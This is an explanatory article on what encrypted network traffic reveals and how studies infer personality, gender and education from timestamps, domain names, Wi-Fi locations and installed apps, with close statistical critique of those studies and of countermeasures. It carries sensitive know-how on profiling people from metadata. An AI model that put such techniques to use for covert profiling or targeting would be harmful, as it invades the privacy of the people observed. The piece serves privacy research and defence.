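# Inferring Personality and Demographics from Network Metadata, and What It Means for AI Assistants

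## What encrypted traffic leaves visible, and how inferences are scored

Network metadata is the information about a communication other than its content, including when it took place, how much data moved, in which direction, and between which addresses. Encryption hides the content but leaves most of the metadata visible, so anyone who carries the traffic can still study its pattern.

In *The Dark Side(-Channel) of Mobile Devices*, Conti, Li and colleagues (2017) surveyed 59 works on traffic from phones and tablets and grouped them under thirteen goals. The most common goals were technical, such as describing the load on a network or recognising which app produced the traffic. Other works tried to infer what the user did in an app, where the user was, or facts like the user's language, religion, health and wealth. Conti and colleagues call the last of these sociological inference.

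Personality, gender, education and occupation are harder to infer than which app someone is using, because nothing in a packet corresponds to them directly. A researcher has to find habits in the traffic that tend to go with the trait, then check the guess against something the person has disclosed. The same problem now arises with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People confide a good deal in them, and the conversations cross the same networks as other traffic.

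### One request, from phone to server

When someone in a café uses a phone to open a page about a blood test on a clinic's website, the phone first needs the clinic's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the Internet. It sends the site's domain name to a resolver, a server that looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS), and receives the IP address. This exchange travels in plain text by default (Huston, 2026, *Encrypted DNS at OARC 46*).

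The phone then connects to that address and begins a handshake under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. The phone's first message normally contains the domain name a second time, in a field called the Server Name Indication, because one server often hosts many sites and has to pick the right one. The phone sends the actual request only after the handshake.

From that point TLS encrypts the rest of the page address, any text the user types, the cookies, and the page that comes back. An onlooker in the café cannot read that the page was about a blood test, but can record the time, size and direction of every packet, the IP addresses at both ends, and usually the clinic's domain name. Size stays informative because encryption barely changes a message's length, unless the sender adds padding (meaningless bytes that disguise the length).

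What an observer can see depends on its position in the network. A mobile carrier takes the Wi-Fi operator's place when the phone uses mobile data. A virtual private network (VPN) carries the phone's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the VPN company's server, which forwards it to its destination.

| Party | Whom it can tie the traffic to | What it sees of the destination | What it sees of the exchange |
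| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wi-Fi operator | A device, or a named person if the network requires a login | IP address, usually the domain name | Times, sizes, directions |
| Mobile carrier | A subscriber and a rough location | IP address, usually the domain name | Times, sizes, directions |
| Wi-Fi operator or carrier, when the user has a VPN | As above | Only the VPN server's address | Times, sizes and directions of the whole tunnel |
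| VPN company | A customer's account and IP address | IP address, usually the domain name | Times, sizes, directions |
| Destination service | An IP address (the VPN's, if there is one), cookies, any account | Everything | Everything, including the text |

A hosting company may receive connections before they reach the clinic's own server. It can also read the plain text if it decrypts the TLS traffic itself, but not if it only relays it.

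Phones suit this kind of study better than shared computers. Bhatia, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Analyzing Encrypted Network Traffic of Mobile Devices*, observe that a phone has identifiers its owner cannot delete like cookies, and that carrier contracts often keep people on one handset for years. A long record from one phone is therefore usually a record of one person, but it does not always show what that person did. Bhatia and colleagues cite a measurement in which 70% of mobile traffic was background traffic, from apps that fetch updates or synchronise by themselves. This traffic may well still be revealing, because it reflects which apps the owner has installed.

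The number of users captured also depends on where researchers record the traffic. According to Conti and colleagues, recording at an Internet provider's edge routers captures thousands of users, while recording at a VPN server captures from tens to a few hundred.

### How far domain names are hidden in 2026

The domain name appears in both the DNS lookup and the TLS handshake, so hiding it takes two measures. Encrypted DNS protects the lookup, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) protects the name in the handshake. Using only one does little, because the name is still visible in the unprotected step.

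Encrypted DNS comes mainly in two forms, DNS over TLS and DNS over HTTPS. Firefox turns on DNS over HTTPS by default in certain regions, and Chrome uses it when the user's existing resolver supports it, according to *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025). The share of queries that are encrypted is hard to establish, even for a single large resolver, Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1. Huston puts DNS over HTTPS at 15% of its queries and DNS over TLS at 10%. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public statistics, gives 6.23% and 6.66% respectively for July to September 2026, with about 85% of queries still unencrypted.

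Part of the gap probably arises because those statistics left out DNS over HTTPS queries from Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) and other large platforms. Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues warned of this omission in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights on Cloudflare* when Cloudflare launched the statistics. The omission cannot explain the difference in DNS over TLS, because adding the missing queries to the total would lower its share further. The encrypted share at this resolver is therefore between an eighth and a quarter, depending on the count. Huston suspects that the share is much smaller at Internet providers' own resolvers, but he has no data from them.

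Encrypted DNS also mainly changes which company can observe the user's queries. The resolver's operator still receives every name, so little changes if that operator is the user's own Internet provider. Huston notes that a full set of one user's queries would make a relatively complete profile of that user's online activity.

ECH splits the opening message of the handshake in two. The phone encrypts the real message, including the true domain name, with a public key that the site publishes through DNS. It then wraps this in an outer message that shows only a generic name belonging to the hosting company. Someone watching learns that the phone contacted a site at that company, but not which one. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), the standard that defines ECH, uses the term "anonymity set" for the group of sites that the true one could be.

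The most thorough deployment figures come from Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*. They scanned 13.4 million domains in February 2025 and found ECH active on 8.2% of them. Cloudflare hosted 99.99% of those. Between April and September 2025, a median of 21% of daily Firefox clients used ECH each day, though a single connection was enough for a client to count. Over the same period, Firefox made roughly 180 million genuine ECH handshakes daily and more than 60 billion that carried only a decoy, or about 330 decoys for every genuine handshake. Browsers send these decoys, which are random data in the ECH field, when a site offers no key, so that real use does not stand out. The count covers connections over TCP but not QUIC, a newer transport.

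Hajda and colleagues also loaded the pages of 150,778 domains that advertised ECH and checked every request for both ECH and encrypted DNS. The first connection protected the domain's name in 97% of cases. Across all requests to the same registered domain, including the first connection, 8.9% of the domains were exposed at least once, often through a subdomain such as the one for images. And 99.74% of page loads exposed at least one hostname, mostly those of outside trackers and scripts. An outside hostname does not name the visited site, but Hajda and colleagues consider it an open question whether the combination of them does.

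These measurements predate several changes. The ECH standard came out in March 2026. In *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?*, Ristić (2026) reported in April that OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most web servers, had just added support, and he expected the new version to take years to spread. A second hosting company, Vercel, has begun a limited rollout. Google describes Android 17 as the first major mobile system with broad ECH support, though Notebookcheck reads the developer documentation as restricting it to apps built for that version. The app's networking library must also support ECH. On iPhones, a developer who tested a working ECH site found that Safari still sent the real domain name in plain text, and posted the result on Apple's forum as *Enable Encrypted Client Hello (ECH, RFC 9849) by default on iOS/iPadOS*. An Apple engineer replied that the company does not discuss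 unannounced plans.

For most connections in 2026, it is safest to assume that the network can read the domain name. Even where ECH works, the IP address remains visible, and it identifies the site if the server hosts only one. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), a study of bulk interception by states, adds that an adversary who can't see the name can use classifiers based on packet timing and size instead. The domain name matters less for an AI assistant than for a clinic, because it shows that someone uses the assistant but not what they discuss with it.

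### Three observers

A passive observer on the network, such as the Wi-Fi operator, the carrier or the VPN company, records traffic without altering or decrypting it. The observer can see times, sizes, directions and addresses, and has to infer everything else. Rescorla and colleagues define the passive attacker more narrowly, as someone who reads packets but sends nothing, not even a DNS query.

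The assistant's provider is an endpoint of the encrypted connection, so it can read the conversation and doesn't need to guess the topic from packet sizes. It also has the user's account and history of use.

A third party may obtain the provider's logs by court order, theft or agreement. It can infer more or less depending on what the provider kept and how much of it the third party obtained, which may be full conversations or only a list of accounts and times. The logs usually don't include packet sizes.

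Results do not carry over from one observer to another. An experiment that predicts personality from the text of chats is evidence of what the provider, or anyone else who gets the text, could infer, but not of what could be inferred by the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, who sees only encrypted traffic.

### The Big Five and the questionnaires behind them

Psychologists commonly describe personality along five dimensions, called the Big Five. Extraversion is sociability and energy, agreeableness is trust and consideration for others, conscientiousness is order and self-discipline, neuroticism is proneness to worry and low mood, and openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas. Each is a continuous scale, and most people fall near the middle.

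Questionnaires measure personality traits by self-report. The Big Five Inventory, which is widely used, has 44 short statements, eight of them about extraversion. Respondents rate how well each statement fits them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, such as one about tending to be quiet, and the researcher reverses those ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is the average of the resulting ratings. For example, someone whose eight extraversion ratings then add up to 28 scores 3.5.

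Every personality result from network traffic, including those of a field study of 61 phone users, is checked against scores like these. A correct prediction therefore means a person's traffic resembles that of people who describe themselves in a certain way. The scores are also noisy, since people's answers vary a little from week to week. If 80% of the variation in a score is real and the rest is noise, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with the score at only √0.8, or about 0.89.

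Cutting the scale into classes causes a more serious loss. If a researcher splits people into "high" and "low" at 3.5, people who score 3.4 and 3.6 land in opposite classes despite giving nearly identical answers, while people who score 3.6 and 5.0 land in the same class.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 phone users, of whom 70 are introverts and 30 extraverts by questionnaire, with these results:

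| | Labelled introvert | Labelled extravert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 introverts | 60 | 10 |
| 30 extraverts | 18 | 12 |

The classifier labels 72 of the 100 people correctly, so its accuracy is 72%. The baseline is the score someone could reach without looking at the traffic, by guessing at random or always naming the most common class. Here, labelling everybody an introvert gives 70%, so the classifier is two percentage points above the baseline.

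Balanced accuracy is the percentage of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes. The classifier correctly identifies 60 of 70 introverts (86%) and 12 of 30 extraverts (40%), so its balanced accuracy is 63%. Always answering "introvert" would get 100% of introverts and 0% of extraverts right, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The classifier has therefore learned something, though it still misses most extraverts.

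Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct. Of the 22 people labelled extravert, 12 are extraverts, so precision is 55%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier identifies. It identifies 12 of the 30 extraverts, so recall is 40%.

A detector that does well in a laboratory test can do poorly in practice if the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything observed, is much lower than in the test. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the conversations on a sensitive topic and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test with 1,000 conversations of each kind, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99%. If the topic occurs only once in every 1,000 conversations, then among 100,000 conversations the same detector flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 others, and its precision falls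 to 8%.

A score can also mislead if readers overlook whether the test was closed-world or open-world. In a closed-world test, every case belongs to a class the classifier was trained on, while an open-world test includes cases that don't. A classifier trained on 100 websites that correctly identifies 95 of 100 visits to them scores 95% in a closed-world test. If the test also includes 900 visits to other websites, and the classifier mistakes a tenth of those for sites it was trained on, it makes 100 + 90 = 190 identifications. Only 95 are correct, so an observer who acts on one will be wrong half the time.

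## A field study of 61 phone users: personality from times, addresses and pages

*When Simpler Data Does Not Imply Less Information* (Park, Matic and colleagues, 2017) examines what a company could infer about a phone's owner from only part of the owner's web traffic, and how much less accurate those inferences would be with less data. To test whether traffic reveals personality, the researchers recruited people in Spain who were willing to share their traffic and answer a questionnaire. Three of the four authors worked for Telefónica, a Spanish phone carrier, and carriers are among the companies that could do this kind of profiling.

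The researchers recruited 200 smartphone users through a volunteer list and a recruitment agency. The only reward was a monthly raffle for a €100 gift card. Of the 200, 94 gave consent, filled in the questionnaires and set up their phones correctly. Recording ran from August 2015 to January 2016 and produced between 8 and 170 days of data per person. The analysis covers the 61 people with at least 30 days of data. They were 35 women and 26 men, mostly aged 25 to 44, and more than half had a university education.

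Each phone sent its web traffic over mobile data through a proxy, a server that passes requests on to their destination. The record leaves out everything people did on Wi-Fi. The proxy kept the full address of unencrypted (HTTP) pages but only the domain name of encrypted (HTTPS) ones, and it did not keep the pages themselves.

The participants took a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and a test of how easily they get bored. They also gave their gender, age and education, and rated how often they bought 14 kinds of product. Park and colleagues split the group at the median of each score. For extraversion, this put 31 people in the high half and 30 in the low half. The researchers used the classifier to predict which half each person was in.

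### Four views of the same traffic

Park and colleagues built four versions of the data, each standing for a company with different access, and tested each version separately.

The timestamp view contains only the time of each web request. Park and colleagues divided the day into morning, afternoon, evening and night. For each part they computed the times of the first and last requests, the number of requests, the time online, and the number and length of sessions, meaning runs of requests no more than five minutes apart. Suppose a phone makes requests at 8:00, 8:03, 8:07 and 8:20. The first three form a session of seven minutes, and the last begins a new one. The time online is 20 minutes, because the requests fall into two of the day's ten-minute slots. With separate summaries for working days and days off, and some measures of how the gaps between sessions were distributed, this came to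 135 features per person, more than twice the number of people in the study.

The header view adds information from the part of a web message that precedes its content. Park and colleagues recorded the number of bytes exchanged and the request method, which is usually GET when a phone requests a page and POST when it submits data, such as a form. They also tried to remove traffic that the phone generated by itself. A program fetched the requested addresses again and dropped those that returned no text, image or video, along with the scripts and style sheets that browsers load automatically. They then recomputed the timing features on the remaining traffic, for a total of 180 features.

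For the domain-category view, Park and colleagues looked up each domain in DMOZ, a volunteer-compiled website directory that listed the technology site TechCrunch under "Computers/News and Media". Each person's profile recorded how often they visited each of 1,325 categories. The researchers tried plain counts and a weighting that gives less weight to categories everyone visits. They then compressed the profiles with latent semantic indexing, which merges categories that tend to occur together.

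The page-text view uses the text of the pages people visited. Park and colleagues downloaded the unencrypted, public pages again from their stored addresses, and a topic model sorted the text into 20 Spanish and 20 English topics by finding words that tend to appear together. A person's profile was their mix of topics. The text excluded anything behind a login or sent over HTTPS.

The researchers trained the classifiers with gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Because the study had so few participants, they tested the classifiers with leave-one-out cross-validation. They trained on 60 participants, predicted the personality of the 61st, and repeated this until each participant had been left out once.

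### What each view predicted

The table gives the balanced accuracy for the five traits and for boredom proneness. Guessing would score 50% on average.

| | Timestamps | Headers | Domain categories | Page text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 69% | 66% | 67% | 72% |
| Openness | 64% | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Conscientiousness | 39% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Agreeableness | 37% | 40% | 56% | 62% |
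| Neuroticism | 57% | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| Boredom proneness | 34% | 56% | 61% | 25% |

Models using timestamps also reached 69% for education, split into higher and lower levels, against a stated baseline of 55%. Models using domain categories reached only 61% for gender, against a stated baseline of 56%, and Park and colleagues say their models could not infer gender. The stated baselines are above 50% because the groups were unequal in size. They apply to ordinary accuracy; the baseline for balanced accuracy is still 50%.

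Among the shopping interests, page text gave 75% for furniture and 73% for travel, domain categories gave 67% for computers and electronics, and timestamps gave 72% for clothes. Richer data did not reliably outperform simpler data. Park and colleagues are cautious about this finding because the website directory had gaps and the page text covered only some of the pages people visited.

### Why traffic might reflect personality

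Extraversion was the only trait that all four views predicted with more than 65% accuracy. The models relied most on weekend-night traffic, variation in weekday-morning use, the gaps between sessions and the number of POST requests. In the page text, the useful topics were health, travel and shopping. Park and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that extraverts use their phones more, for stimulation, and are keener on travel and shopping. The paper doesn't report the direction of the effects, so a reader can't tell whether the extraverts were online more or less on weekend nights.

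The important features for predicting conscientiousness were how long people were active in the morning, how much their weekday mornings varied, and how much traffic they generated on weekend nights. Psychologists have repeatedly found that conscientious people tend to rise early, and Park and colleagues suggest that the models detected this pattern.

However, the timestamp view also included morning activity, and conscientiousness scored 39% there. Park and colleagues attribute this to background traffic, which they say hid the pattern until they filtered it out. That is plausible, given the large share of background traffic that Bhatia and colleagues report. But in their discussion, Park and colleagues also list conscientiousness among the traits that timestamps reveal, which contradicts their results.

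The researchers' explanation for openness is more speculative. They suggest that curious people visit a wider variety of sites, but they could not trace the predictions back to particular categories because of the compression step. The times of the first request in the morning and the last at night mattered most for predicting education, and the researchers leave the reason to future work.

Park and colleagues suggest that timestamps predict clothes shopping because extraverts like to shop. It is odd, though, that neither domain categories nor page text appears in their main results for clothes, since either could have shown visits to clothes shops.

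### How much of this could be luck

Park and colleagues report no test of whether chance could have produced their scores, but their tables contain enough data for a rough one. The calculations below are not theirs.

A classifier that tossed a coin for each of the 61 people would get half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 61), or about 6.4 percentage points. A score of 69% is 42 people out of 61, about three standard deviations above that average. Coin tosses would do that well about once in 400 attempts, so 69% would be convincing if Park and colleagues had tried only one combination.

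Park and colleagues tried at least 72 combinations of target and view. There were 18 targets (the five traits, boredom proneness, gender, age, education and nine products that enough people bought) and four views, one of which, the domain categories, came in two weightings. If 72 models guessed independently by coin toss, there is about a 15% chance that at least one would reach 69%. Four or five would pass 60%, the threshold for the main results. The study published 19 scores above 60%, so chance alone is not enough to explain them. Chance is also a poor explanation for the scores of 75%, because the probability that any of the 72 would score that high is less than 1%.

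But chance explains the low scores just as poorly. Page text gave 25% for boredom proneness, or about 15 people right out of 61, and a coin is exactly as unlikely to get 15 right as 46. Of the 24 scores in the table above, ten are over 60% and seven are 40% or lower, while coin-tossing would produce one or two of each. All 24 scores average about 55%, and the six for timestamps average 50%.

Leave-one-out testing can itself push scores below chance. Suppose 30 people score high on a trait and 30 score low, and a classifier that has found no pattern predicts whichever class is more common in its training data. Leaving out a high scorer leaves 29 high and 30 low, so the classifier wrongly predicts "low". Leaving out a low scorer makes it wrongly predict "high", so it gets all 60 people wrong. Boredom proneness had 31 high scorers and 30 low scorers. The same classifier would get every low scorer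 wrong, and its training data would be evenly split for every high scorer. If it broke ties at random, its balanced accuracy would average 25%, which is also the score that page text got.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured this effect on random data, using a score on which chance is 0.5. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, averaged 0.23, while random forests, which combine many decision trees, averaged 0.48. Gradient boosting also uses trees, so the effect on Park and colleagues' results was probably closer to that for random forests. When Austin and colleagues corrected a published medical analysis that used XGBoost, the same boosting software, its score rose only from 0.796 to 0.817. But they found the bias strongest in models whose settings discourage complicated patterns, and Park and colleagues tried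 some settings of that kind. The bias may therefore explain some of the low scores, but it cannot explain the high ones and may have hidden a little real signal.

Two other problems cast more doubt on the high scores. The first is that the coin-tossing calculation understates the role of luck. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, compared accuracy measured on small brain-imaging datasets with accuracy on fresh data. For 100 samples, the coin-tossing calculation gives a margin of about 7 points either way, but the margin in practice was at least 10. If the 6.4-point margin for 61 people grows in the same proportion, to about 9 points, then about ten of 72 worthless classifiers would pass 60%, or about half of the 19 that did.

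The other problem is that Park and colleagues made several choices after seeing the scores. They tried a range of minimum recording periods and counted how many targets passed 60% with each before settling on 30 days. They compared several kinds of classifier, and for each view they kept the boosting settings that did best across all the targets. Their main results use one weighting of the domain categories for extraversion and the other for openness. Choosing the boosting settings for all targets together, rather than for a single trait, limits overfitting, but they kept no participants aside to check the final choices.

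Varoquaux shows how much such choices can change a result. He took brain scans, scrambled the labels so there was no real pattern to find, and ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The best variant scored 52% with all 12 scanning sessions and 71% with only four. The same worry extends beyond Park and colleagues. *Predicting Relationship Labels and Individual Personality Traits from Telecommunication History* (2020) cites critics who attribute the higher scores in phone-based personality research to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in a small dataset.

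Extraversion has the strongest support, because all four views scored between 66% and 72% on it. These results aren't independent, though, since they come from the same 61 people and the same questionnaire answers. Domain categories were the most consistent view, averaging 63% across the six traits and never falling below 56%, although the choice between weightings probably inflated those scores. The data probably contain some real signal, but it is weaker than the best scores suggest. Measuring its strength would require a new group of participants, with all the settings fixed in advance.

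### What 69% means for one person

Suppose the 69% for extraversion is real. An observer who has not looked at the traffic faces even odds on whether a participant is in the high or the low half. Information theory measures such uncertainty in bits, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth one bit. If a classifier is right with probability p for both halves, the uncertainty that remains after its guess is

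H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

At p = 0.69, about 0.89 bit of uncertainty remains, so the guess supplies only 0.11 of the one bit. An accuracy of 75% would supply 0.19 bit, and the 61% accuracy for gender supplies about 0.04 bit.

A label of "extravert" raises the odds that a person is an extravert from even to a little over 2 to 1, and 31 people in every 100 receive the wrong label. That is a weak basis for any decision about an individual, but an advertiser choosing between two versions of a message for a million people might still find it useful.

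The classifier could never have reached 100%, because the questionnaire itself is noisy. The extraversion scores had a reliability of 0.81, meaning that an estimated 81% of their variation is not noise. If the scores follow a bell curve, even a perfect measure of extraversion would put people in the same half as the questionnaire only about 86% of the time. The classifier's 69% is roughly halfway between guessing and that limit. "High" extraversion here means only a score above 44, the median of this group.

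### What an outsider could have seen

The proxy exposed more of the HTTPS traffic than a carrier or Wi-Fi operator can see, and some of the results depend on this extra visibility.

| Feature | Visible to an outsider under HTTPS? |
| --- | --- |
| Sessions, gaps, time online | Yes, from packet times |
| Number of requests | No, only the number of connections and packets |
| Bytes exchanged | Yes, approximately |
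| Request method (GET or POST) | No |
| Which requests were automatic, by fetching each address again | No, because the full address is encrypted |
| Category of the domain | Yes, when the domain name is visible |
| Page text | No |

HTTPS hides more of the header than Park and colleagues state. They say that everything they took from it except the full address is also observable for HTTPS. But when a phone opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, it sends the proxy a CONNECT request that contains the domain name. The GET and POST requests that follow are encrypted, and even the proxy cannot read them. A phone that connects without a proxy doesn't send a CONNECT request at all. The number of POST requests, which helped to predict extraversion, could therefore only have come from unencrypted traffic.

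HTTPS weakens the result for conscientiousness more. The 74% score came from the header view, and Park and colleagues attribute the improvement over timestamps to the removal of automatic traffic. That step needs full addresses, which were available for much of the web in 2015 but which HTTPS hides. An outsider could filter more crudely, for example by ignoring domains belonging to advertising networks or the phone's operating system, but Park and colleagues did not test whether the result holds with such a filter. The domain-category view also used the filtered traffic, so an outsider could reproduce it only in part.

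The timestamp results transfer best, because packet times are visible even when traffic is encrypted. But they show what a carrier could infer from a month or more of one person's mobile traffic, and the operator of a café's Wi-Fi might see only an hour of it.

### The authors' conclusions on HTTPS and transparency

Park and colleagues conclude that HTTPS removes the page-text view but leaves the other three, so it "should not be understood as a full privacy solution". Given the objections to the header view, this conclusion is narrower but still holds, because times, volumes and most domain names remain visible.

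They present their findings as a basis for negotiation as well as a warning, because a company that can profile people from limited data could also offer to collect less. For instance, an advertising exchange with access to full page addresses could offer to use only domain names, and users could decide whether to accept less relevant advertisements in return for less exposure.

They also argue that companies should disclose what they infer and why, as well as which data they collect. Few people who agree to let a company collect timestamps would expect it to derive a personality profile from them. Personality and boredom proneness are associated with impulsive buying and gambling, so a company could abuse such profiles by targeting people who are susceptible to either. This argument does not depend much on the profiles being accurate, since a company can also treat someone badly because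 of a wrong label.

Park and colleagues do not expect transparency alone to solve the problem. They cite work showing that people don't read long privacy notices, that short ones leave out necessary details, and that people often give up long-term privacy for a short-term benefit.

### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants, but three later studies overlap with parts of it.

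*Visited Websites May Reveal Users' Demographic Information and Personality* (Lien, Bai and Chen, 2019) is the study closest to the domain-category view. Lien and colleagues logged the browsing of about 510 people with a browser extension, reduced it to 92 site categories and the hours when each person was active, and tried to predict scores on a six-dimension personality test. Three of their four methods worked best with settings that made them nearly ignore the browsing data, and they acknowledge that these models may have been close to predicting the average score for everyone. When they first sorted the users into clusters and trained a separate model on each, the lowest error that any method reached for a trait fell by 4% to 7%, depending on the trait. Their best models identified gender correctly for 70% of people, against a baseline of 55%. With eight times as many people as Park and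 colleagues had, they could predict gender more clearly but personality hardly at all.

Matic, one of Park's co-authors, also worked on *Personality is Revealed During Weekends* (Khwaja and Matic, 2019), which used readings from phone sensors, such as noise, light, movement and location, along with logs of calls and screen use. With 166 people and the same median split and leave-one-out testing, the study classified all five traits with 68% to 73% accuracy, including agreeableness and neuroticism, for which the Spanish traffic data had been of little use. Weekend behaviour was more informative than weekday behaviour for extraversion, agreeableness and openness, which fits the weekend-night features in the earlier study. But a network observer has almost none of these sensor readings, so the result does not confirm that traffic reveals personality.

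Mahmood, El-Shahawy and colleagues (2026), in *From Packets to Patterns*, used data closer to what a real outsider would have. They routed students' phone traffic through a VPN for seven weeks and kept only times, volumes and domain names, roughly what an Internet provider could see. Of the 42 students who enrolled, 25 supplied enough data. The students reported their stress, sleep and loneliness every week but took no personality test.

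Mahmood and colleagues also corrected for multiple testing. They compared 70 patterns of phone use with three outcomes, for a total of 210 pairs, and tested each pair twice, once for differences between students and once for changes within the same student from week to week. A pair counted if it passed either test, so about 20 pairs would pass a conventional 5% threshold by chance. They used a stricter threshold to limit the share of false findings, and 18 pairs passed. Simple traffic summaries also showed some links after the same kind of correction. Students with a sharper contrast between active and quiet hours slept better and felt less stressed, and those who streamed more were lonelier. These are associations within a group of 25 students, and Mahmood and colleagues did not try to predict a new person's answers.

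## Larger datasets: campus Wi-Fi logs, call records, app lists and activity trackers

Results from a study of 61 people could easily be due to chance. Researchers have also looked for personal traits in larger datasets, including a university's Wi-Fi logs, call records, lists of installed apps and fitness tracker data. The results are fairly consistent for gender, which can be inferred from most records of the apps and websites a person uses. Personality is harder to infer. Researchers have repeatedly detected extraversion, but their results for the other four traits vary from study to study.

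### Gender and degree level on a campus network

*Demographics Inference Through Wi-Fi Network Traffic Analysis*, a 2016 conference paper by Li, Ma and colleagues, covers 28,158 users of 98 Wi-Fi hotspots on one university campus from September 2014 to January 2015. The traffic log contained no names, but it included each user's gender and degree level (bachelor's, master's or doctoral), so the researchers could check every guess. Three of the six researchers, Li, Zhu and Ma, published a longer version in 2017, *Demographic Information Inference through Meta-Data Analysis of Wi-Fi Traffic*, which covers 22,843 users and reports higher scores. The scores below come from the longer version.

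Luck hardly matters with 22,843 users, so any doubts about the result have to concern what the classifier learned. A classifier that tossed a coin for each user would typically score within about a third of a percentage point of 50%, whereas with 61 people the typical error was 6.4 points.

The researchers described each user with four groups of features. Application features record the services the user contacted, which the researchers identified from the Host field of unencrypted web requests. Category features sort those services into types, such as news, shopping and communication. Location features record where on the campus the user connected. Traffic statistics include session length, packet size and the number of requests per session. The researchers then trained a random forest to predict gender or degree level from combinations of these features.

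Most applications are of little use for guessing gender, because men and women use them about equally. To find the telling ones, Li and colleagues computed the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of each application's audience:

ε = −Σ θ(a) log₂ θ(a),

where θ(a) is the share of the application's users who belong to group a, and the sum runs over all the groups. If half of an app's users are women, its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two groups, and knowing that someone uses the app doesn't help at all. If 90% are women, the entropy falls to 0.47 bit. With three degree levels the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

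The researchers considered only applications that at least 10% of users had used, which removes many that look one-sided just because few people use them. They also dropped users at random from the larger groups until the groups were equal in size. Otherwise, on a campus with twice as many men as women, an app equally popular with both would have a two-thirds male audience and would wrongly seem to indicate gender. Games and sport were more popular with men, and fashion and shopping with women.

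The table gives the accuracy with all four groups of features and with only the two that would remain if every website used HTTPS.

| Features | Gender | Degree level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four groups | 82% | 78% (76% in another of the paper's tables) |
| Location only | 69% | 76% |
| Traffic statistics only | 66% | 57% |

The HTTPS rows come from a simulation in which the researchers assumed that encryption would hide everything in the request, including the names of the services. In the conference paper, they call this a lower bound on what leaks. An observer in 2026 can usually still read the domain names, so they would keep much of the application and category features and probably get better results than those in the lower two rows.

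Li, Zhu and Ma's 78% accuracy for education is about 28 percentage points better than always guessing the most common of the three degree levels, which would be right about 50% of the time. With traffic statistics alone, the gain is only 7 points. Li, Zhu and Ma instead compare their result with a random guess among the levels, which would be right 33% of the time, and this makes the gain look like 45 points. For gender, 82% is 32 points better than a coin toss, but the gain would be smaller if one gender outnumbered the other and the baseline were always guessing the more common one.

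### Does location stand in for the dormitory?

Using only the locations where people connected, the classifier identified the degree level of 76% of users, almost as many as with all four groups of features together.

Location may simply stand in for dormitory and department, though Li and colleagues treat it as a sign of how people move around. Universities often house undergraduates and doctoral students in different buildings, and Chinese universities commonly house men and women separately. Doctoral students also spend their days in laboratories that first-year students rarely enter. If the classifier picked up these patterns, it would not work in a shopping centre, and someone who already knows which building is the doctoral dormitory would have little need for it. Training on one campus and testing on another would help show whether this is the case, but all the users in this study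 came from the same 98 hotspots.

The traffic statistics performed worst, although they are the features most likely to carry over to other places. They are also most of what a café could collect from a single hotspot if the domain names were hidden.

It also isn't obvious who would need this attack, since the university already knows its students' gender and degree level. Li and colleagues have outsiders in mind, such as a Wi-Fi company that sells targeted advertising or someone who sets up a fake hotspot. An outsider would need access to hotspots all over the campus to get the location features, and the gender and degree level of some users to train the classifier. The researchers assume that some users' details are public.

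However, an attacker could infer gender from much less data. Li, Zhu and Ma still identified it correctly for 77% of users with a tenth of the traffic. If that tenth was spread over the five months, it would include many of a person's usual places and apps, so the 77% may not hold for a single afternoon's traffic.

### Two countermeasures on the campus network

Li, Zhu and Ma also tested two defences. One was to change the device address, the number that identifies a phone to a hotspot. An observer uses this address to link a person's sessions into a long record, and changing it breaks the record into pieces. Accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points. That would still leave accuracy in predicting education at about 66%, well above the 50% baseline. The defence also doesn't work against the operator of a network that requires a login, who can link the sessions by account instead.

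The other defence was dummy traffic, which is extra connections made only to confuse an observer. It lowered the accuracy for education to about 46–48%. This is a complete success, because an attacker could get 50% by ignoring the traffic and always guessing the largest class. It looks like only a partial success when compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

However, fake connections don't change the phone's location, and location alone gave 76% accuracy. An attacker who used only location should therefore get most of the accuracy back. Dummy traffic disguises what a person does online, while a changing address hides that the same person was in the library yesterday and the dormitory last night.

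### Gender from a list of installed apps

Adding apps and websites to the other features seems to have helped a good deal in predicting gender, since neither location nor traffic statistics alone came close to 82%. *Your Installed Apps Reveal Your Gender and More!* (Seneviratne, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2015) tested how well installed apps alone predict gender. At the time, any app developer, or any company with tracking code in an app, could collect the list of apps on a phone without the owner's knowledge. The researchers collected these lists from 218 Android users, 131 men and 87 women, who had each installed about 40 apps.

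Men and women had installed about the same number of apps, so the number didn't help predict gender. But Pinterest was more popular among women, while Google Translate and a Reddit reader were more popular among men. About 70% of the women had no paid apps, compared with 50% of the men. The researchers also tried using the mix of app-store categories on each phone and the words in the apps' descriptions, where "decor" was associated with women and "network" with men.

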